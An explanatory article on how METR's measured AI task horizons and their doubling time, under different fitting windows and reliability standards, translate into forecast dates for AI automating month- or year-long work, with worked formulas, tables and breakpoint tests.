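# How forecast dates for AI automation depend on the doubling time of task horizons

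## What a task horizon and its doubling time measure

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 under the name "time horizon". By METR's figures, the best model of 2019 could do work that takes a programmer about two seconds, and the best model of February 2026 could do work that takes about twelve hours. Many forecasts of when AI systems will take over AI research extrapolate this growth to some longer task. Their dates depend heavily on the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

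Forecasts based on task horizons depend on two statistical fits. The first estimates a single model's horizon from its successes and failures, and the second estimates the doubling time from the horizons of many models. Both depend on records of how long people take to complete the tasks.

### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems of eight hours each. Even the shortest HCAST tasks were too long to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the team wrote 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One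 three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

METR based the task lengths on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Most of the people were outside contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. For most tasks, METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which suits times that differ by multiples. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the time at eight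 hours and uses the average score that people reached in about that time as the pass mark.

METR has less human data than the number of hours suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports about four human attempts per task in the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR has used since January 2026. For 29% of those tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

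### From pass rates to a horizon

METR then runs AI models on the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators place it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a pass or a fail. Pass rates fall as tasks get longer, and the team summarised the fall, for each model separately, with a logistic curve:

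p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people and p is the probability that the model completes it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals one half at x = 0. Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight given to each task that has many near-copies in the set. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how sharply p falls as t increases around h.

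The same equation written as odds is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, halving the task's length doubles the model's odds of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as its example and gives it a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Suppose for simplicity that the slope of GPT-5's curve is 1, so that making a task four times as long cuts the odds of success to a quarter. The model then has a 50% chance of success on a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long (about 34 minutes), and a 20% chance on a task four times as long (a little over nine hours). These chances are averages across tasks of a given length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time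 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 34 minutes in this example is the 80% horizon, which is the same measure at a higher standard of reliability. A research note by METR (2026) gives the general formula, h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallower slope puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207). If both keep that pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given length two to two and a half doublings after the 50% horizon does. The method cannot yet measure horizons at much higher standards of reliability. One of the paper's main authors, in a later note for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need some 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

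### From horizons to a doubling time

For the second fit, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points by least squares. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, whether from two seconds to four or from one hour to two. With base-2 logarithms, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

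The first and last models in the series give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2 (February 2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, so the horizon doubled about every six months. The regression gives a somewhat longer doubling time because it also uses all the models in between.

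The exponential growth is an empirical finding because, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The slope of the trend is also more certain than the individual horizons. METR's twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. He could not test whether stronger people had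 attempted the harder tasks. That possible bias would change the slope because it affects long tasks more than short ones.

A doubling time of d months multiplies horizons by 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months, and 16 for three months. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Small differences in doubling time become large as they compound. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies horizons by about 11, and a three-month doubling time multiplies them by 256.

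### What a horizon is not

A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human twelve hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, and METR does not publish their running times. Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

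Horizons are based on how long tasks took contractors who, like new employees, had no prior context. They do not measure the share of a job that a model can do. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers; one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore replace far less than two hours of an experienced employee's time. Horizons also vary with the type of work, and METR has found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

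Records from inside AI companies also suggest that task horizons are shorter on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam puts the 80% horizon on everyday research work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, compared with four hours on METR's tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment, and the comparison mixes different models and ways of estimating task length, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with METR's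 experiment with its own code.

Even a true doubling of the horizon may not double the amount of work people can hand over. The METR author's note gives two reasons. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Also, a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

### Models trained to reason

Much of the dispute about doubling times concerns a change in how companies train their models. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Reasoning models then go through a further stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, working through it in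 text before answering. Because the program checks only the final answer, nobody has to write out the intermediate steps. Training then makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more probable.

OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Lee counts from the full version, o1, which followed in December. It could do tasks of about 40 minutes, compared with four minutes for GPT-4.

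METR's tasks resemble the problems in this training because a program scores them too. In the note, the METR author acknowledges that anything a program can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities at least slightly. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

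### Targets, and two slopes from one series

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a target horizon, the task length that will mark automation. The crossing date is the day the extended trend reaches it. Kwa and colleagues chose one work month, 167 hours, because an AI that could do a month's work in any field would surpass most people at founding companies or making scientific discoveries, and because a new employee begins to be useful after roughly a month. Others prefer a longer target, such as a work year of 2,000 hours, which is twelve times as long and so takes about 3.6 more doublings to reach.

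People disagree about how long a task horizon must be to count as automation, but that is a separate question, and one month and one year are only examples here. Both are well outside the measured range, since no task in the 228-task set is longer than 30 hours. The one-year horizon is also less clearly defined, because most year-long projects involve other people, while METR's tasks involve only the model. Results on these tasks therefore can't show whether a model with a one-year horizon would need a manager.

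Even forecasters who agree on the target can get different doubling times, depending on the period they measure. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. If the true value were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the second doubling time would be nearly five months.

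Regressions on the full set of models show the same split. With the original tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days (which it rounds to seven months) for all models released since 2019, and 109 days for those released since 2024. With the enlarged task set, the estimate since 2024 fell to 89 days. The original measurements therefore support growth of about 3.6-fold a year if the fit begins in 2019, or about tenfold if it begins in 2024.

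## Converting a doubling time into a date

Besides a target horizon and a doubling time, a forecaster needs a starting point, usually a recent model with its measured horizon and release date. Call the starting horizon h, the target horizon H and the doubling time T. After x days of steady doubling, the horizon is

h × 2^(x/T)

The trend crosses the target when this equals H. Dividing both sides by h and taking base-2 logarithms gives x = T × log₂(H/h), so

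crossing date = start date + T × log₂(H/h)

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR estimates its horizon at 320 minutes. A work month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, so 4.97 doublings remain. If each takes 196.5 days, the trend reaches one work month 976 days after the release, in July 2028.

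Some forecasts give growth per year instead. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The wait in years is then the logarithm of H/h divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. A 31-fold increase at tenfold a year takes one and a half years, which gives a date of May 2027.

Kwa and colleagues count only working hours in a month. A forecaster who mistakenly used the 720 hours of a 30-day calendar month would add 2.1 doublings, or 14 months at the slower pace. METR dates each model by its public announcement, so a crossing date is a forecast of when a model with the given time horizon will become public. Its developer will probably have had it for some time by then.

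### How errors carry through to the date

An error in the doubling time T is multiplied by the number of doublings left. With five doublings left, each day of error in T moves the crossing date by five days. An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same amount however far away the target is. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the trend needs one extra doubling and reaches the target T days later.

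Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with o1, using a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one work month would then take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024, which gives a forecast of September 2029. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years and move the forecast to mid-2034, while a starting horizon half as long would add only 0.6 years and move it to April 2030.

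This imbalance shrinks as models approach the target. With one doubling left, doubling T and halving the horizon delay the date by the same amount. Twofold errors in the two are also not equally plausible. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, treating human times differently changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Starting from Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 196.5 days, a 10% error in T moves the one-month crossing date by 98 days, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves it by 236 days. On this evidence, errors in the human times affect a one-month forecast more through the starting horizon than through the doubling time.

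ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the same crossing date forward by 70 to 109 days. Changing the fitting window has a much larger effect, because it can cut the doubling time by more than half.

### Crossing dates for three doubling times

METR's January 2026 figures include three doubling times: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 88.6 days for those since 2024. The table applies each one to Opus 4.5 and to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026 and whose task horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The dates are calculated from METR's measurements, assuming the doubling time stays constant, and are not METR's forecasts.

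| Starting model and 50% horizon | Doubling time | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 196.5 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
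| Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 130.8 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 88.6 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Starting from Opus 4.5, the slowest and fastest doubling times give dates almost 18 months apart for a one-month task horizon, and two and a half years apart for a horizon of one work year. The choice of doubling time matters more for longer targets because the two doubling times differ by 108 days, and each remaining doubling adds that difference to the gap.

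The gap between the slowest and fastest forecasts narrows as models improve. Opus 4.6's horizon is only 3.8 doublings short of one work month, which reduces the gap for that target to about 13 months. Once the best model's horizon reaches half a work month, only one doubling will remain and the gap will be 108 days. Forecasters who disagree about the doubling time may still be years apart on longer targets.

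Changing the task horizon that counts as automation also moves the forecast date more when the doubling time is longer. Going from one work month to one work year takes 3.6 doublings, or nearly two years at 196.5 days per doubling but only about ten months at 88.6 days.

The same formula also predicts the best model's horizon on a given day. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026, almost a year after the release of Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 19, 36 and 90 hours on that day. The longest task in the January set takes 30 hours, so that set could not have distinguished 36 hours from 90 with any confidence. The November update matters here because it includes much longer tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially.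 That is compatible with all three doubling times, so telling them apart requires measuring the horizon.

### Starting from the latest model or from the fitted line

The table starts from the measured horizons of individual models. This makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but any error in a model's measurement also shifts the forecast date. The alternative is to start from the horizon that the fitted regression line gives for the start date.

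Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon alone can shift the forecast date by two years. Its confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, the low end puts the one-month crossing date in October 2028, and the high end puts it in October 2026. That gap is larger than the 13 months between the dates produced by the slowest and fastest doubling times in the table. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has insisted that METR's warnings about noise in this measurement are meant literally.

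METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is narrower, at 170 to 729 minutes. At the slower pace, the low end puts the crossing date about six months later and the high end about eight months earlier.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The leading model was then Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and extending the long-run trend from there gave a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 provided a new starting point, and by early March she judged her forecast much too conservative.

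Restarting the same slow trend from Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours gives about 38 hours for the end of 2026, close to her 80th percentile. But if the model's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the result would be about 17 hours, below her original extrapolation. A forecaster who restarts the trend from each new leading model will revise the date each time, partly because of real progress and partly because of measurement noise.

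Noise also makes forecasts that start from the current leader somewhat early on average, because a model is more likely to take the lead when its measured horizon happens to be too high. Fitting a line to many models reduces this bias but doesn't remove errors that the models share. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a task set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured horizon.

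If growth has sped up, a line fitted to all models since 2019 may run below the recent ones, so the forecast would start from a horizon that the best models have already passed. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, lay above their long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Starting from o3's horizon and using their doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of one work month in December 2028, about half a year before their central estimate of mid-2029, which is based on the fitted trends.

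A reasonable compromise is to take both the slope and the starting horizon from a line fitted to the same period. A least-squares line passes through the average of its points, so a line fitted only to recent models stays close to them, and the choice of starting point matters less. The horizons should also come from the same task set. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which is 0.6 doublings, or about four months at the slower pace.

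Restarting the forecast from successive models also gives a rough check on the doubling time. If T is right, the crossing date should stay roughly the same as new models come out. With T at 196.5 days, the one-month date falls in March 2029 starting from o1, October 2028 from o3, July 2028 from Opus 4.5, and February 2028 from Opus 4.6, so it moves about a year earlier over little more than a year of model releases. With T at 88.6 days, the dates from all four models fall between November 2026 and February 2027.

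Much of that stability comes from the fit, because METR estimated the 88.6-day doubling time from models of this same period. Only Opus 4.6 came out after METR had published the estimate, and its horizon is also the noisiest. The comparison shows that the faster doubling time better describes growth from late 2024 to early 2026, but it cannot show how long that growth will last.

### Demanding 80% success

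An AI system that fails half its month-long tasks has arguably not automated them. Requiring 80% success replaces the 50% horizon with a shorter one. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the 50% horizon stays k times as long as the 80% horizon. The stricter standard then has the same effect as a constant error in the starting horizon, delaying the crossing date by T × log₂(k), where T is the doubling time.

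In METR's data, a model's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings to a forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5, this delays the date when the horizon reaches one month by 15 months if the doubling time is 196.5 days (from July 2028 to October 2029), and by under seven months if it is 88.6 days (from February to September 2027).

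The ratio varies between models. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, tdo (2025) quotes METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. Its 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long. The simplified curve in the previous section gave an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, so GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually with task length than that curve does. A ratio of 5.5 adds 2.5 doublings, slightly more than a ratio of five.

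Treating the delay as fixed assumes that the slopes at the two standards stay nearly equal, as Kwa and colleagues found them to be. A commenter on *metr time horizons now 10x year*, discussing Opus 4.6 and other recent models, likewise says the two horizons have historically moved "in lockstep". If the 80% horizon began to double more slowly, the delay would grow with every doubling left. With seven doublings left, a doubling time ten days longer would add about 70 days to the delay.

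In METR's small experiment with its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. A forecaster who wants AI to do what an experienced employee does in a month could therefore set the target at 5 to 18 work months of contractor time. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 15 to 27 months at the slower pace and 7 to 12 months at the faster.

This adjustment is much less reliable than the one for 80% success. Most of the repairs that METR timed for both groups took a maintainer only five minutes, and a contractor may spend most of such a job learning how the code works. On a month-long project, the contractor would have time to learn, and the ratio could be much smaller. The formula uses a constant ratio, so it would then overstate the delay.

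### METR's forecast for one work month

Kwa and colleagues published their own forecast for one work month at 50% success, but their paper gives inconsistent end dates for the range. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, while the discussion gives an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The main text on extrapolation matches the discussion, with an interval about two years wide around a central estimate of mid-2029. When the paper first appeared in March 2025, Infobae's news report *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gave METR's range as late 2028 to early 2031. Anyone quoting the forecast should say which version it comes from.

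The team tested how much the date depended on their data and methods by varying them in several ways, 10,000 times for each, and recording the crossing date each time. They resampled the tasks, runs and models at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, to see how much the result depended on the particular sample. They also varied the weight given to groups of similar tasks and the strength of regularization in the logistic fits. To account for differences in human completion times, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor that reflected how much those times vary.

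The resulting dates stayed fairly close together because few of these disturbances produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. Random errors in task lengths largely cancel out, since some estimates are too long and others too short. This test would not detect an error that made all the estimates too long or all of them too short. At a doubling time of 207 days, the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would move METR's central date about eight months earlier or later.

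The two-year interval is therefore narrower than METR's actual uncertainty. It doesn't account for whether growth on these tasks carries over to real work or whether the trend will change, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two questions.

They also repeated the extrapolation using only models from 2024 and 2025. This moved the crossing date from around mid-2029 to 2027, with some probability of a crossing as early as late 2026. They had little confidence in this result because it relied on only seven leading models.

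## Choosing which models to fit

Leaving out every model released before 2024 moved METR's forecast for a one-month horizon about two years earlier. This changed only the fitting window, the range of release dates for models included in the regression.

METR has published doubling times for several time windows, using three task sets: the 170 tasks of March 2025 (TH1), the 228 tasks of January 2026 (TH1.1) and the longer tasks of November 2026 (TH2).

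| Task set and source | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Leading models in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 | 12 |
| TH1 without the shortest tasks, same paper | 2023 to 2025 | about 172 days | not given | not given |
| TH1, same paper | 2024 | 143 days | not given | not given |
| TH1, METR in January 2026 | since 2019 | 195.8 days | 162–223 | 17 |
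| TH1, same update | since 2023 | 165.3 days | 129–211 | not given |
| TH1, same update | since 2024 | 108.9 days | not given | not given |
| TH1.1, same update | since 2019 | 196.5 days | not given | 11 |
| TH1.1, same update | since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 | not given |
| TH1.1, same update | since 2024 | 88.6 days | not given | not given |
| TH2, Kinniment and colleagues | recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | not given | not given |

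The 172-day doubling time follows from a growth rate that Kwa and colleagues estimate is about 20% higher than that of the full series. In every group of estimates, the doubling time is shorter when the window starts later. According to the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR first estimated a doubling every three to five months for 2024, based on only six data points.

The 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 can only describe recent models. If the horizon had started at GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and doubled at that rate, about every 110 days, it would have passed 30,000 hours by November 2026, which is more than fifteen work years. A forecaster should therefore compare the 3.6 months with estimates for models since 2023 or 2024, not with the seven-month doubling time for the full series.

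The confidence intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. To calculate them, METR resamples task families, tasks and runs and refits the line, but it keeps the same models each time. An interval of 107 to 161 days therefore shows how far the estimate could move with other tasks of the same kind, but not how far it could move if a company had released a slightly weaker model or released it three months later. This omission matters most when the fitted period contains few models.

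The line is also fitted only to leading models, those that had the longest horizon when they came out. For TH1.1, METR remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR also warns users of its tracker that it may skip some releases. Because the series has only 11 leading models, missing one can noticeably change an estimate based on a short window.

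### Long and short windows

A long window gives a more precise slope because it contains more models and spreads them over more time. If n models lie evenly over L years and scatter around the line by s doublings, the standard error of the slope is about

3.5 × s / (L × √n) doublings per year

If the scatter around the trend is half a doubling, a doubling time of 207 days estimated from twelve models over 6.2 years would have a range of about 190 to 228 days, allowing two standard errors either way. On the same basis, a doubling time of 89 days estimated from seven models over two years would have a range of about 77 to 106 days. The short-window estimate is less precise, but scatter of this size could not by itself turn 196 days into 89.

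The long window's other advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to choose a start date. The next table shows how much that choice can matter. For each of nine models that held the lead when they came out, it gives the constant doubling time that would connect the model's horizon to that of Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-3.5 horizon is Lee's rounded figure, the GPT-2 horizon comes from TH1, and the rest are METR's TH1.1 estimates.

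| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time from this model to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 187 days |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | 145 days |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 116 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days |
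| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | |

The doubling time is shortest when the comparison starts from GPT-4o and returns to its long-run value when it starts from GPT-5. Horizons grew only from 3.5 to 5 minutes between March 2023 and May 2024, then rose twelvefold in nine months. A comparison that starts in 2024 begins at the end of the slow period and includes the whole rise. Adding 2023 brings in the slow period too, which largely explains why METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for the later models with 2023 included and 89 days without it.

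In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.5, that extra year of data delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon by seven months. The horizon data give no particular reason to start the fit on 1 January 2024. It is a round date, and METR could just as reasonably have chosen September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

The argument for a short window is that next year's models will be far more like recent ones than like GPT-2. Companies now train their leading models to reason and to use tools over many steps, whereas GPT-2 could only continue a short text. If growth sped up when training changed, including older models biases the estimate, and adding more of them makes the wrong slope look more certain.

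In early 2025 there was little evidence for leaving out the older models. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, excluding the shortest tasks, and found that when extended backwards it agreed with the trend since 2019. If the pace had changed greatly in 2023, the two would have differed. The test had less power to detect a change in 2024 because few later models existed.

The models released in 2025 strengthened the case that the trend had changed. On the original tasks, a fit to the 2024 models alone had given a doubling time of 143 days. Once METR had measured the 2025 models, the estimate for all models since 2024 fell to 109 days. The full-series estimate fell only from 207 days to 196 over the same period. A long window responds slowly to new models, which protects a forecaster from noise but makes a real change slower to detect.

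### The pull of the earliest models

Least squares gives most influence to the models whose release dates lie farthest from the average. Statisticians call this influence leverage. For a straight line through n models, the leverage of one released at time t is

1/n + (t − t̄)² / S

where t̄ is the average release date and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the release dates from that average. Leverage runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the line has to pass close to that point wherever the others lie.

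The average release date of the nine models in the table is November 2023. GPT-2, released almost five years earlier, has a leverage of 0.72. Opus 4.5 has 0.22, GPT-3.5 has 0.19, and the November version of GPT-4, released at the average date, has 0.11. METR's own series also includes GPT-3, from 2020, which reduces GPT-2's leverage.

A line fitted to all nine models gives a doubling time of 184 days. Leaving out GPT-2 shortens it to 142 days, and leaving out GPT-3.5 as well shortens it to 131. Fitting only the five models since 2024 gives 90 days. The 131 and 90 days are close to METR's 130.8 and 88.6, so the nine models are a fair stand-in for the longer list. Much of the dispute over whether the doubling time is seven months or four is therefore about whether to include three models from before ChatGPT in the fit.

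METR's measurements of those three models are also the least reliable in the series. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work in METR's scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on every task outside the shortest collection. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and used the originals' release dates. Some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and this guessing affects the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds lies in a gap between the shortest tasks, most of which take 2 to 15 seconds, and the main collection, where most tasks take more than four minutes.

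These weaknesses matter little for the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that removing GPT-2's assigned zeros had a negligible effect. In the nine-model fit, changing GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to four lengthens the doubling time by only 13 days, because it moves one end of the series by one doubling and the series spans more than 13. The early models' high leverage is a problem only if growth has changed since they came out, in which case even an accurate measurement of GPT-2 would pull the line away from the current pace.

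METR's January update shows that pull. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling times estimated from models released since 2023 and since 2024 both fell by about a fifth, but the full-series estimate stayed at 196 days. METR had carried over the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without measuring them again, and it noted that the new points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

### Testing for a breakpoint

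The first statistical sign of faster growth was that o3's time horizon lay above the long-run trend line of Kwa and colleagues (p = 0.006). If new models had still followed that line with the usual scatter, about six in a thousand would have landed this far above it. The result held when the team scored tasks on a continuous scale instead of as pass or fail.

That is good evidence that o3 was unusual for its date, but much weaker evidence for a new doubling time, because one high point could also come from a single upward step or an exceptional model followed by ordinary ones. The p-value also assumes that o3 wasn't chosen for its high result. That is reasonable because o3 was the newest model, but someone who had searched all twelve leading models for the most surprising one would have to multiply the p-value by twelve, which gives 0.07.

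A breakpoint test uses the whole series instead. The analyst first fits one straight line, where h is the horizon and t is the release date in years:

log₂ h = a + b × t

and then two lines that meet at a date c:

log₂ h = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − c)

Before c, the last term is zero, so horizons grow by b doublings a year. After c, they grow by b + d doublings a year. If d is clearly above zero, the pace has increased.

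The nine models in the table are enough to illustrate the test, but not to replace a test on METR's full data. The single line leaves a total squared error of 10.9, measured in doublings. The best pair of joined lines breaks in May 2024, at the release of GPT-4o, and reduces the error to 1.6. Horizons double every 248 days before the break and every 93 days after it.

The broken line was bound to fit at least as well as the single line, since it has two more adjustable parameters, d and c. Analysts therefore apply a penalty for each extra parameter, and with so few AI models in the data, the choice of penalty can decide which line scores better. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, the improvement in fit is 17 points and the penalty for the two parameters is 4.4, so the broken line scores much better. Under the corrected Akaike criterion, which is much stricter with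 small samples, the penalty is 19 points, so the single line scores slightly better. Adding a tenth AI model that lay close to the broken line would lower that penalty to 15 points, and the broken line would then score better under both criteria.

The p-value for the change of slope also needs correcting, because the break was chosen after seeing the data. If May 2024 had been chosen in advance, the p-value would be about 0.001. But the search tried seven dates, one at each model between the first and the last, and any noisy series will seem to bend somewhere. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of dates tried, which gives about 0.008. A better one generates thousands of artificial series from a single straight line with realistic noise, finds the best break in each, and counts how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

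Even 0.008 overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the errors of different models as independent. The models are tested on the same tasks, so any quirks in those tasks affect all their results. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. After the apparent break, the horizon rises from 5 minutes to 60, crossing most of that 2-to-30-minute range. Some of the apparent break may therefore come from the tasks, and a proper test would also repeat the procedure on resampled tasks.

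Joined lines also cannot represent a sudden step. If the two lines need not meet, the best fit has horizons doubling every 253 days up to GPT-4o and every 120 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward, with a jump of about two doublings in between. The total error is 1.3, hardly better than the joined lines' 1.6, so we cannot tell from these nine models which shape is right. But the choice changes the forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5, the joined lines' doubling time of 93 days gives a one-month horizon in early March 2027, while the separate lines' 120 days gives one in mid-July. If the series does contain a jump, fitting joined lines turns part of it into a faster slope, which the forecast then extends.

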